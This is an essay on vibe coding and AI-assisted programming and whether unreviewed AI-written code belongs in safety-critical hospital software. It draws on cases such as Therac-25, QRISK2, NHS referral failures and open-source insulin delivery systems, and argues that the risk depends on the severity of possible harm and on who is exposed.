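# Vibe coding and safety-critical hospital software: when it is acceptable, and why the audience matters

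## What vibe coding is

Vibe coding is a way of making software in which a person tells an AI system in ordinary language what a program should do, then uses the program without reading its code. The term dates from February 2025, and Collins Dictionary made it the Word of the Year for 2025. People with no training in programming now build working applications this way. Whether vibe coding has any place in hospitals, where some software can injure patients if it fails, depends partly on what the term covers. People use it for practices that involve very different amounts of checking.

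Source code is the text, in a programming language such as Python, that tells a computer what to do. A specification is a written statement of what a program is supposed to do. In a code review, a programmer reads a proposed change before it is merged into the program, usually as a "diff", which shows the lines added and removed. A test runs all or part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. A program's tests are together called its test suite. A prototype is a program made to try out an idea. Production use is use in real work, by people who rely on the result.

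Vibe coding uses large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, combines an LLM with tools that edit files and run programs. The software engineer Simon Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, defines agents as systems that "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A coding agent writes code, runs it, and uses any error messages to revise it until the program does what the person asked for.

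### Karpathy's post and the definitions that followed

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and a former head of AI at Tesla, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X. He described talking to his coding tool by voice and asking for trivial changes, such as less padding on a sidebar, because he was too lazy to find the setting himself. He accepted every change and no longer read the diffs. He pasted error messages back in without comment, and when the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew until he could no longer follow it without real effort. He wrote that the idea was to "forget that the code even exists", but he limited his endorsement from the start, calling the approach "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". Karpathy is also an expert programmer, so the term has never been only about amateurs.

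Six weeks later Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, summarized the post as "building software with an LLM without reviewing the code it writes". The software author Martin Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, defines the term in nearly the same way, as prompting, trying the program out and prompting again "without looking at any of the code". Neither definition depends on who typed the code. If a model wrote every line but a programmer reviewed the code, tested it and could explain it to someone else, Willison calls the result ordinary software development.

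Fowler calls that other practice agentic programming, and Willison calls it agentic engineering. In it, AI agents write the code, while a skilled person specifies what the code should do, checks it and takes responsibility for it.

In vibe coding, the developer judges a program by watching whether it runs as expected instead of reading the code, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), an academic review with the same title as Fowler's article. Running a program shows how it handles the inputs that were tried. Someone who reads the code can also see what it will do with other inputs, or notice that it doesn't handle them sensibly. This is why the definition depends on whether the developer reads the code.

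### How much the person reads

A programmer can read all of the code an AI writes, none of it, or some of it. Dan Shapiro, whose scheme Willison (2026) summarizes, divides this range into levels zero to five, borrowed from the six levels of driving automation.

| Level | Shapiro's name for it | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes the program, taking suggestions and pasted snippets |
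| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over unimportant pieces and reviews them in full |
| 2 | Junior developer | Programs together with the model and reviews every line |
| 3 | Developer | Leaves most of the writing to the model and reviews code full-time |
| 4 | Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans while agents do the rest |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Supplies specifications; nobody looks at the code |

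Agentic programming covers levels 3 and 4. In vibe coding, as at level 5, nobody looks at the code, but Karpathy's weekend projects had nothing resembling level 5's factory.

This scale is separate from how independent the AI is. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) rates independence on six levels, based on what an agent may do without permission and what the human must still approve. At L2, the tool proposes edits across several files and the person approves each diff. At L3, it runs commands on the developer's machine. At L4, it plans, writes, tests and submits on its own, and the person approves only the finished outcome. The same product can work at L2 in one session and at L4 in the next.

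On that scale, Karpathy's weekend projects rate about L2, which is fairly low. The tool showed him its changes and he clicked "Accept All". Somebody else could let an agent work alone all night at L4 and then read every line it wrote the next morning. A permission step gives a person the chance to read the code but doesn't ensure that they do. *Coding With AI* (2025) likewise uses two measures to distinguish vibe, AI-assisted and agentic coding: how much the model does and how much engineering effort the human puts in.

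A lot of professional work falls between vibe coding and careful review of every line. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reports that code output per engineer at the company had grown 200% in a year, that review had become a bottleneck, and that many changes were getting "skims rather than deep reads". (The company was launching an automated reviewer at the time, so it had a reason to emphasize the problem.) The programmer Thorsten Ball writes in *Do you have to know every line of code your agent writes?* that before the agent starts, he usually knows what the code should do and how he will test that it does exactly that.

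### How the term widened

Willison was already complaining in March 2025 that people applied "vibe coding" to any code written with AI help. This broader meaning has since reached the research literature. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 266 sources, about 70% of them blogs, preprints and other material outside peer review. Of the 239 that define vibe coding, 69% describe it as producing code from natural-language prompts, 33% as agentic or semi-autonomous development and 24% as AI-assisted development in general; a source can fall under several headings. To cover all of these, the paper adopts a minimum definition that does not address whether anyone reviews the code. It treats Karpathy's version as a "stricter form" at one end of a range. Many of the sources also describe far more checking than he did. Of 157 that report on how people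 work, 69 mention automated tests or similar checks as a routine step.

Other authors deliberately use the term more broadly. Jha and colleagues acknowledge the original sense but choose the broad one, in which the amount of human review varies with the tool and the workflow. An academic definition by Meske and colleagues, which *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) cites, describes people and AI in "collaborative flow to co-create software artifacts through natural language dialogue". It does not specify whether anyone reads the artifacts.

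*Vibe Medicine* (2026), a paper on AI in biomedical research, uses both terms differently, which can confuse medical readers. In it, vibe coding means stating a goal and letting the model carry it out, while agentic engineering means putting the model in a loop where it calls tools, inspects results and revises its plan. That second definition describes how the software is arranged, so it can include work that is still vibe coding in Fowler's sense, such as an amateur letting a powerful agent loop for an hour and never opening the code.

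Several people have tried to make the vocabulary clearer. Willison proposed "vibe engineering" in October 2025. Karpathy took up "agentic engineering" in 2026, and *What is agentic engineering?* (Gutowska, 2026), an IBM explainer, defines it as using engineering expertise to orchestrate and oversee agents. In a talk quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy says that vibe coding raises the floor for everyone, while agentic engineering is about "preserving the quality bar" of professional software. The new terms have not helped much. Addy Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, calls vibe coding a "suitcase term" that people now apply to both a weekend hack and a disciplined engineering process.

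The distinction matters because an argument can be sound for one sense of the term and worthless for the other. By September 2026, Anthropic was merging over 30,000 code changes a day. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer quoted by Willison, says production code written by Claude should meet a higher bar than human code, and that the company checks it with many tests, automated reviews for bugs and security, and programs that feed the software odd inputs every day. Anthropic's results are therefore evidence about agentic programming with extensive checks, not about an app that a clinic manager made on a Sunday without ever reading the code. Likewise, bugs in unread amateur apps are poor evidence against a professional team that uses agents and reviews what they produce, and a hospital that banned "vibe coding" in the wide sense would ban that team's work too.

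### A blurrier boundary

In May 2026, Willison (2026) admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* that Fowler's distinction no longer described his own work. Although he had 25 years' experience and had drawn the distinction himself, he no longer reviewed every line his agents wrote, "even for my production level stuff". For example, he didn't review a routine part of a web service that queries a database and returns the result, because he knew that Claude Code would get it right, with tests and documentation.

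He defended this by comparison with a large company, where engineers don't read the source code of an image-resizing service that another team hands over. They read the documentation, resize a few images and look at the code only when something breaks. But he was uneasy about the comparison because Claude Code, unlike a human team, has no reputation to lose. He also saw a risk of what he called "normalization of deviance", in which each piece of unread code that turns out fine makes it more tempting to trust the agent on the occasion when it is wrong.

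By August Willison's view had moved further. Willison (2026) wrote that checking an agent's changes sometimes means reading every line, but that eyeballing code "has never been the most effective way to validate a change". In October Osmani and two co-authors described how the Claude Code team reviews code. They called "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for asking what could go wrong with a change and which check should catch it.

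That seems right, but the better question only works for people who can answer it because they know what could go wrong and have a check that would catch it. Willison could skip the database query because he knew what a bad one looks like and how it would show up. For anyone else, the crude question is still informative. It also makes sense to ask the question about each part of a program separately, since one person can now use agentic programming for the difficult parts of a system and something close to vibe coding for the dull parts.

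### Two hard cases

The first hard case is code that nobody has read but that has passed extensive testing. Bun is a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs. It has 22 million downloads a month, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and other companies' production software depends on it. In 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for much of the job.

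The change added more than a million lines. Sumner spent most of eleven days watching the agents' output for problems and fixing the process that generated the code, instead of fixing the code by hand. He could do this because Bun already had a test suite with a million checks, written in a third language, so he could run the same tests on the old and new versions. Agents also reviewed the code to find faults. Claude Code has run on the result since June, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed".

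Jiacai Liu (2026) objected in May that no one had read all of the new code. Liu argued that tests confirm known behavior on known paths but do not show what happens when errors occur, when the system is under stress, or when several things happen at once. Liu is right about what tests can show, and months of uneventful use only partly answer the objection.

StrongDM, a security company, went further and banned humans from writing or reviewing code in its "software factory", as Justin McCarthy (2026) explains in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. People write specifications and scenarios, and agents work until the software satisfies them. Some of the team had more than 20 years' experience with systems that had to be highly reliable. Willison saw a demonstration and found it "very convincing", but within weeks he was also calling the approach ["wildly irresponsible"](Willison).

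By the letter of the definition, both Bun and StrongDM's products are vibe coded, at least in the parts nobody read. Both are also agentic programming, because skilled people specified the behavior, built the checks and are responsible for the outcome. Neither label is enough alone. "Vibe coding" means that nobody read the code, regardless of what other checks, if any, replaced the reading. Bun relied on a million checks that existed before the new code did. Spawn, an online game that agents maintain largely by themselves, relies more on catching problems after release. The agents ship changes every hour, read the error reports and can undo a bad change in 30 seconds. Willison thought this worked surprisingly well for a game but had trouble imagining it where more was at stake. Karpathy checked his weekend projects by looking at the screen.

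The second hard case is the reverse, in which somebody has read the code but could not follow it. Suppose a doctor who has never programmed asks for a small tool, scrolls through 400 lines of Python and approves them. On a literal reading of Fowler's definition, this is no longer vibe coding, because someone looked at the code. But the doctor could not have spotted a mistake, so the software is no safer than if the file had stayed closed. *The Role Specialization Model (RSM)* (2026) covers this case because its test is whether the developer "reviews and understands" every line. Graham Dumpleton, a veteran Python developer who had agents write an entire testing library under his direction, also emphasizes understanding. He writes that vibe coders hope for the best because they "lack the knowledge to judge what came back".

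Reading the code only counts if the reader would notice an error, and who would notice depends on the error. A programmer can follow every step of a formula for kidney function without knowing that it is the wrong formula for the patient.

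## How hospital software can harm a patient

Software can also hurt a patient when its formula is correct. Doctors calculate many children's doses from body weight, and a usual single dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is 15 mg per kilogram. Suppose a nurse vibe codes a calculator for the ward that multiplies any number entered in its weight box by 15. A child who weighs 20 kg should get 20 × 15 = 300 mg. If a parent gives the child's weight in pounds and a colleague types "44", the program treats the number as kilograms and shows 44 × 15 = 660 mg, which is 2.2 times the right dose.

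Nothing on the screen looks wrong. Many twelve-year-olds weigh 44 kg, and 660 mg is the correct dose for them, so a check for impossible weights would not catch the error. The multiplication is also correct, so a programmer reviewing the code could easily approve it. The calculator has no unit beside the weight box and no field for the child's age, which could have exposed the error because 44 kg would be a strange weight for a six-year-old.

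### What counts as safety-critical

Software is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure someone, given how it is used. A program fails, in the sense used here, when it does something other than what its users need, even if it doesn't crash and its code contains no mistake. For example, the calculator fails when it shows 660 mg.

Some people use the term more narrowly. Increment's *Inside the complex world of life-saving software* (2018) applies it to a "narrow slice" of software that lives depend on, and its examples control hardware such as aircraft, reactors and medical devices. The dose calculator doesn't control any hardware, but it can still harm the child because a person acts on the number it shows.

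People often confuse three other labels with "safety-critical". Software is business-critical if its failure stops an organization from working or costs it a lot of money, as a hospital's billing system might. It is secure if attackers cannot misuse it, and private if patients' information reaches only the people entitled to see it. The calculator could be secure and private, storing no names and running on a locked computer, and still more than double a dose. The labels sometimes overlap. If a security weakness let an attacker change the 15 to a 50, the calculator would cause an overdose.

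### From fault to harm

Safety engineers break the path to an injury into steps. A fault is a defect in the software, its data or the description of what it should do. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a dose figure that is too high. A hazardous situation arises when a person is exposed to the hazard, for example when a nurse draws up 660 mg for the 20 kg child. Harm is the resulting injury.

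The missing unit can harm the child only if somebody enters the weight in pounds and somebody then prescribes the dose on the screen. Even then, one dose of 33 mg per kilogram would probably do no lasting damage. But if the prescription is for four such doses a day, the child gets 132 mg per kilogram daily instead of 60, and several days of that can injure the liver. Staff may catch the error before then. With a common syrup that contains 250 mg in 5 ml, the nurse would have to draw up 13.2 ml instead of 6 ml, and might stop to ask why. A pharmacist might also query the prescription. Neither is certain to happen, especially if the staff assume that the computer has already checked the dose.

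The fault in the calculator lies in what the nurse asked for, so an AI system that followed the request exactly would have produced the same calculator. Leveson and Turner (1993) write in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that most computer-related accidents have come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions, and few from coding errors.

Whether software is safety-critical also depends on where people use it. As Leveson and Turner write, "Safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used". If a lecturer sets the same program as an exercise for pharmacy students, a wrong answer loses a student a mark. If staff use it on a children's ward, it becomes safety-critical, even though its code has not changed.

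### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that Leveson and Turner investigated, is a clear example of how hospital software can harm a patient. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the machine, and hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients. Three died of complications, one of whom already had terminal cancer. A fourth died of cancer, but would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation had they lived. Another lost a breast and the use of her arm, and the sixth survived with scarring and a minor disability.

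The Therac-25 treated shallow tumors with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it used an electron beam about 100 times stronger, with a target and a filter in its path to turn it into a treatment dose. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The main danger was that the strong beam could come on with the wrong equipment in front of it.

In March 1986, an operator at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, was setting up a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. She typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed, and changed it to "e" for electrons. She finished within the eight seconds or so that the machine needed to set its magnets. One part of the software had already set up the beam for X-rays, while another part picked up the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. The software didn't check that the two settings matched, and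 the patient received a radiation overdose.

The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manual did not explain, and a dose well below the prescribed one, because the overdose had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did. The patient was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. He should have received 180 rads (a unit of radiation dose), but later simulations estimated that he received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. An AECL engineer reportedly told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital put it back into service, and within days the same sequence of keystrokes led to a second man's fatal overdose.

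AECL's engineers could not reproduce the error at first. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the operator until he could repeat her keystrokes at her speed and produce the error on demand. By then the Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years. Long uneventful use was poor evidence against a fault that appeared only when an operator typed a particular correction at a particular speed. For the same reason, months of running without visible problems may be limited reassurance about a program like Bun.

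The Therac-20, an earlier model, had the same bug as the Therac-25 but hurt nobody. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when a new class of students began training on it, because the students made odd corrections at the console. The problem then stopped for months. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits that kept the beam from turning on in a dangerous state. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these safeguards on the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. Its 1983 safety analysis left out software errors.

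Leveson and Turner argue that finding the bug would not have been enough to make AECL's machine safe, because a different software error caused the overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. Complex software will always contain another bug, they argue, so a machine should never be built so that one software error can kill. On a hospital ward, a nurse or pharmacist who knows roughly what a dose should be serves the same purpose as the Therac-20's protective circuits.

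### A wrong result that looks right

The Therac-25's false underdose and the calculator's 660 mg are both wrong outputs that look plausible. Hospital software can also lose or misfile information, stop working, or leak records. A leak mainly violates privacy, while the other failures can injure people directly.

A less obvious case of wrong output involved QRISK2, a formula that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. British family doctors (GPs) use the score to help decide whether to offer treatment such as statins. The company TPP had built a QRISK2 calculator into SystmOne, its record system for GPs. Medical records label diagnoses with short clinical codes (not program code), and the calculator and SystmOne used different sets. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), some codes were missing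 from the calculator before it went into SystmOne, and errors in matching the two sets made the problem worse.

The formula was sound. According to an NHS England letter published by the doctors' magazine Pulse, the errors arose when the calculator filled itself in from the patient's record. Doctors who cleared it and typed in the history by hand, or who used QRISK2 online, avoided the mapping error. Anyone testing the calculator by hand would therefore have missed it.

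TPP identified the problem in April 2016 and estimated that it had affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, with errors going back as far as 2009. The MHRA (2016), the United Kingdom's regulator of medicines and medical devices, judged the overall risk low. TPP expected that only a "handful" of patients had crossed a treatment threshold and would need to see their doctor again. That early estimate came from the company whose system had produced the wrong scores, but it is plausible, since most of the scores were only slightly off.

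The small size of the errors also explains how they lasted about seven years. When a radiation machine burned six people, their injuries eventually led to an investigation. But if a patient with a falsely low score went without a statin and had a heart attack, it would look like any other heart attack, and nobody could tell afterwards whether the software had contributed.

### Missing information

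Software can also harm a patient by leaving out information that a doctor needs. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) examined how hospitals pass information to GPs when patients go home. Pulse describes one of its cases, in which a patient had a bile duct procedure in hospital and later saw a GP about continuing pain. The discharge summary did not mention the procedure, so the GP did not know about it. The patient died of pancreatitis, a known complication of such procedures. A person may have left the procedure out, so the case is better evidence of the harm missing information can do than of how software loses it. HSSIB also found several incidents in which hospitals had created summaries or other letters but never sent them.

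The software's role is clearer in the NHS e-Referral Service, which GPs in England use to refer patients to hospitals. The service gives each hospital a worklist of referrals that need attention. A referral leaves the list when someone accepts it or books an appointment. HSSIB's *Electronic patient record systems* (2026) explains that a referral also leaves the list after 180 days without any action. A patient whom the hospital has overlooked for six months therefore disappears from the list that might have reminded staff. In October, HSSIB's *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* (2026) highlighted this as a risk to patients. Nothing in the description suggests that the code malfunctioned, and the rule probably seemed a sensible way to keep the list tidy.

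Transmission faults can affect many people at once. *Encompass failures affected 44,657 referrals, including 1,423 for suspected cancer* (Love Ballymena, 2026) covers communication failures in Encompass, Northern Ireland's electronic health record. *Thousands of hospital discharge letters may not have reached GPs* (Potigny, 2026) reports that about 7,300 letters issued in Jersey since February might not have arrived electronically. These figures are for referrals and letters. The number of patients harmed is much harder to establish, because a late cancer diagnosis can have several causes.

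National statistics don't show how common such harm is. NHS England's *Digital clinical safety strategy* (2021) cites a search of 13.7 million safety incidents from England and Wales that linked 2,627 of them, or about one in 5,200, to health IT failures. The strategy warns that staff under-report incidents, and the count is also bound to miss failures that go unnoticed, like QRISK2's. Paper records go missing too, and the same strategy describes electronic systems that have reduced medication errors and patient mix-ups.

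### Outages

The e-Referral Service also shut down completely several times in the days after it replaced an older system on June 15, 2015, according to Digital Health's *New E-Referral Service still has issues* (2015). Nearly two weeks later it was still timing out for users with large worklists. ITPro's *NHS admits 33 faults in e-Referral service* mentions a GP who could enter only one patient out of four. The agency in charge did not expect the remaining faults to endanger patients.

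An outage can still be dangerous. NHS England points to evidence that downtime causes delay and confusion, and a ward has a serious problem if staff cannot see which drugs its patients have had. But staff know the system is down and can turn to paper or the telephone. An outage is the safest way for the dose calculator to fail, because the nurse sees an error page and does the multiplication by hand, probably after checking whether the weight is in kilograms.

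### Rotas, beds and handover lists

A referral worklist looks like office work, and so do many of the tools that hospital staff are likely to build for themselves. The NHS has been inconsistent about whether its safety standards apply to such tools. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) notes that the two mandatory standards cover clerical as well as clinical software. Later guidance limited them to products that affect the "real-time or near-real-time direct care" of patients. Tracing how a fault could lead to harm is a better test than either wording, because the answer can differ between failures of the same tool.

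A staff rota is the schedule of who works when. If a rota program leaves a night shift one nurse short, the ward sees the gap and phones for cover, perhaps at some expense, so the error is a business problem. If the program fills the shift but none of the staff can resuscitate a newborn, the headcount looks right, and the ward may not notice the mistake until an emergency. A rota program is safety-critical if the ward relies on it to get the mix of skills right.

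A bed-allocation tool matches waiting patients to free beds. If it books two people into one bed, the porter discovers the error when bringing the second patient to it. If it fails to act on an infection warning and sends someone with influenza to a bay of patients having chemotherapy, the placement looks normal until people fall ill. It could also drop a patient in the emergency department from the queue, delaying their treatment until somebody asked about them.

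The ward handover list is the simplest of these tools, and I would expect it to cause the most dangerous errors if many wards didn't still keep a second copy on paper.

Outgoing staff use a handover tool to tell the next shift which patients they have and what remains to be done. If a row goes missing, the night doctor does not know that a patient's potassium needs checking at ten o'clock. The list still looks complete, as if the ward had one patient fewer. The tool is safety-critical wherever the next shift relies on it alone. Given one prompt, an AI system would probably produce a version that looks finished.

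Whether software is safety-critical depends on how bad the injury could be and who would catch the error in time. Counting every indirect harm would make even payroll safety-critical, since unpaid nurses may stop coming to work, but that chain of events is long, and many people would notice and act before a patient suffered. Medical software standards account for severity by grading software according to the worst harm it could contribute to.

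Hospitals often have no record of this reasoning. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organizations in England in 2025, and 178 of them reported 14,747 digital tools in use, counting a product once for each organization that used it. Where the organizations supplied data on safety assurance, 70.1% of the tools had no safety documents on file. Those tools are not necessarily unsafe, and some may have been checked carefully, but without the documents a hospital cannot easily tell which of its lists and calculators could injure someone.

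## Audience: who bears the cost when the software fails

Tracing a fault through to an injury shows how badly a program could fail. Who would be injured also matters, because it affects who is entitled to accept the risk. Suppose the nurse who made the dose calculator also vibe codes a program to track when she last took her own migraine tablets. If it loses an entry, she may take a tablet too early. She knows that she made the program in an evening and that nobody has checked it, and she can stop using it whenever she likes. The 20 kg child whose dose comes from her calculator does not know how it was made or whether anyone has checked it, and cannot decide to stop using it.

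### The argument step by step

Adults may take risks with their own bodies that nobody else may impose on them. People climb mountains and eat mushrooms they picked themselves, and most others regard this as their own business, provided they roughly know what they are doing. Relying on a program whose code you haven't read to manage your own migraine tablets is a risk of the same kind.

Someone who accepts a risk for themselves has not accepted it for anyone else. The child's parents agreed to hospital treatment knowing it carried some risk, but they assumed that somebody competent had checked the staff's tools. Nobody asked them whether they accepted the risk of using a calculator that a nurse made in an evening.

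Patients mostly can't protect themselves from a software risk they never accepted, the way a shopper can by spotting a wrong price at the till. They never see the program, and few could read it. They seldom notice a wrong output. A parent who watches a nurse measure out 13.2 ml of syrup, for example, has no reason to know that 6 ml was right. They can't easily refuse to let a program choose the dose, because they don't know that it did, and they could only refuse the medicine itself. Some patients and families are better placed to catch errors than others. An unconscious patient can't catch any, while the parents of a child with epilepsy may know the usual doses better than a junior doctor does.

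If patients cannot check the program, the people who build it and put it into use are responsible for checking it. They must provide evidence that it is safe enough, and how much they need depends on the possible harm. A glance at the screen is enough for a page that shows the lunch menu, but the evidence for a dose calculator should satisfy a skeptical pharmacist who has never met the person who built it.

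Willison tells people to go ahead with a personal tool "where if there's a bug it hurts only you", but calls vibe coding for other people "grossly irresponsible". Fowler, in *Vibe Coding*, recommends it for disposable software with "a limited audience", meaning the author or close collaborators who "understand and accept the risks involved".

Willison's rule is stricter about sharing. Taken literally, it forbids two friends from swapping a recipe app, which seems excessive. Fowler's rule allows that, but a hospital team could misread it as also allowing a calculator shared among ward staff, since they are a close group of collaborators. Patients take medicine based on the calculator's results. For hospital software, therefore, the audience has to include everyone a failure could affect, whether or not they use the program.

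### Objections

Doctors, nurses and patients don't read the code inside an infusion pump, and they don't need to. They do need evidence that the pump works, and a hospital can have that evidence because the manufacturer's engineers tested the pump, other hospitals have used it for years, and there is a company to complain to. Willison applies a similar standard to business software: he wouldn't want a customer database until at least two other giant companies had used it successfully for six months. When somebody has just vibe coded a calculator, nobody has read its code or used it.

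The objection does hold for bought software that comes with no evidence, and NHS organizations in England have no safety documents on file for many of their tools. A commercial calculator with no track record and no documents deserves no more trust than the nurse's.

Another objection is that builders misjudge the risk even to themselves. Their consent means little if they don't know roughly what they are consenting to, and that is hard to know when they haven't read the program's code. Diabettech's *Bolt AI into your loop*, an article on a diabetes technology blog, describes an example. A paid Android app packaged a user's diabetes records for a chatbot and presented the reply as a review of the user's insulin settings. The article reports 490 runs of this process on its author's own record, across eleven AI models.

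One model proposed fourteen different values for his sensitivity factor, which is how far one unit of insulin lowers a person's blood glucose. The values ranged from 30 to 180, and his current setting was 56. A correction dose is the excess glucose divided by this factor, so a setting of 30 would nearly double every correction and a setting of 180 would cut it by about two thirds. Someone who ran the app once would have seen only one of the fourteen values, apparently checked. The developer withdrew the app after Diabettech published the results.

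A person's right to take a risk doesn't make the risk small. Misjudging it does little harm with a recipe app but may be fatal with an insulin-dosing app. Other people may also be hurt, for instance if a bad dose makes the builder pass out while driving.

A private tool can also expose other people's information. A junior doctor might vibe code a to-do list that only she uses and enter patients' names and test results. A crash would inconvenience her, but if the list stores the names on an open web server, the patients lose their privacy. Fowler warns that vibe coded applications often expose sensitive information. A program's audience therefore includes everyone whose data it holds, even if it has only one user.

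In his 2025 advice to beginners, Willison allowed personal tools that handle private information only if the builder is very sure how data might leave the machine. People who cannot read code will find it hard to be sure of that. He preferred that beginners start in a sandbox, a locked-down environment. In the version he described, a program could not contact other sites.

Fowler's exception for collaborators raises a different problem, because people may consent without understanding the risk. The nurse could tell her colleagues that she made the calculator with AI and that it might have bugs, and they would probably agree to use it. But that warning is too general to help them much. They would need to know that the calculator takes weight in kilograms and accepts pounds without an alert, and a colleague who remembered that would be unlikely to make the mistake. A newly qualified nurse may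 also feel unable to refuse a tool the ward manager recommends. Even colleagues who understand everything can consent only to risks they bear themselves, such as wasted time, and not to a child's risk of an overdose.

One objection is that doing without the program has risks too. Nurses make mistakes when they multiply by hand, and patients never agreed to those. I think this objection is correct, so the builder has to show that the ward is safer with the calculator than without it. That still takes evidence, and the comparison has to include errors that hand calculation wouldn't produce. For example, a nurse who works out the dose on paper writes down the weight, and may notice that she has written "lb" instead of "kg".

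### Audience and severity

Who gets hurt and how badly are independent of each other, as four examples show.

| | Worst harm is trivial | Worst harm is death |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the builder is exposed** | A log of the nurse's own running times. She can vibe code it freely. | A program that sets the builder's own insulin doses. The decision is the builder's, but they need strong evidence for their own sake. |
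| **Other people are exposed** | A sign-up sheet for the staff party. The builder should say who made it and fix what people report. | The ward's dose calculator. It needs evidence that convinces someone independent before anyone uses it. |

The severity of a possible failure determines how much evidence a program needs, and the audience determines who may judge that the evidence is enough. Builders often reassure themselves about one when the problem is the other. A program that doses insulin needs strong evidence even if its builder is the only user, and a program that only produces a list may still have other people relying on it.

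Most real programs fall between these corners, and it matters how many people are exposed as well as whether anyone is. Diabettech points out that a clinician who gives poor advice affects only their own patients, whereas a bad model version in a shared service reaches every user at once.

### Building your own insulin system

Some people with type 1 diabetes run home-assembled software that could kill them if it fails. Their bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to supply it themselves. Many wear a sensor that reads their glucose every few minutes and a pump that delivers insulin, both as a steady background supply, the basal rate, and as larger single doses called boluses, usually for meals. Too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, and too much can cause a coma or death. In automated insulin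 delivery (AID), a program reads the sensor and adjusts the pump day and night.

Patients and their relatives built such systems years before companies sold any. OpenAPS began as a toolkit that only its founders used. Loop, an iPhone app, followed in 2015. Milos Kozak developed AAPS, an Android app that uses the OpenAPS algorithm, for a family member in 2016. The AAPS project now estimates that it has about 10,000 users.

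Open-source automated insulin delivery (AID) systems are not vibe coded. Volunteers wrote their core years before the term existed, and anyone can read the code. But most users, like vibe coders, probably run code they have not read. According to *The Clinician's Guide to Understanding Open-Source AID Systems* (Downs, 2025), they follow step-by-step instructions to load prebuilt software and need no advanced coding skills. They rely on the work of others in the community for their safety.

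Part of that work went into limiting what a bug could do. According to its published design, OpenAPS's first algorithm never gives a bolus, because pumps limit the size of each bolus but generally not how often one can follow another. It only changes the basal rate temporarily, and it caps that rate at the lowest of the pump's maximum, three times the person's highest scheduled basal rate, and four times the rate scheduled for the current hour.

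For someone whose scheduled rate is 1 unit an hour all day, the cap is at most 3 units an hour. If a bug makes the program send the same "maximum rate" command every five minutes for an hour, each command only renews the last one, and the person gets 3 units instead of 1. If they need a unit of insulin for every 10 g of carbohydrate, they can offset the extra 2 units with about 20 g of sugar, or a small glass of juice. If the program could send a one-unit bolus every five minutes, it would deliver 12 units in the same hour, and the person would need 120 g of sugar, which they couldn't eat while asleep.

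If readings are missing or contradict each other, the program lets the pump return to its ordinary schedule, so the person is no worse off than before they had the system. A newer OpenAPS algorithm gives small boluses. Before each one, it checks the pump's records and insulin reservoir level, and it delivers no more than a third of the insulin it calculates the person needs.

New users also have to earn the automation. AAPS's *Completing the Objectives* sets out a series of stages that unlock in order:

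- Users pass a multiple-choice exam. A wrong answer locks that question for an hour.
- For at least seven days the app only makes suggestions, and users key at least 20 of them into the pump by hand.
- They spend about another week learning how the app arrives at its suggestions, and set their own maximum rate.
- For five days the app controls the pump but can do little except cut insulin when glucose is falling.
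- Only then may it add insulin to bring high glucose down.

Reaching basic automation takes about six weeks. Developers also test changes. Downs reports that panels of experienced users try updates before general release. Diabettech's *A world of pure imagination* describes how the blog compared methods of cleaning up sensor data on 5.9 million real glucose readings from 154 people before offering a new method to two of the projects.

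Someone vibe coding an insulin controller from scratch could ask for all the same limits, and a good model might suggest some of them unprompted. But the vibe coder wouldn't know whether the cap worked without reading the code or triggering the failure it guards against. They would also have no other users to run into the bug first.

The evidence on these systems is fairly good. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) calls one randomized trial a landmark. It compared a modified version of AAPS with ordinary pumps and sensors in 97 people, about half of them children. After 24 weeks, the AAPS group spent 71.2% of the time in the target glucose range, up from 61.2%, while the other group fell from 57.7% to 54.5%. After adjustment, the AAPS group spent 3 hours and 21 minutes more per day in range. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis. But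 the trial was too small to rule out rare disasters, and its participants did not assemble the system alone at home.

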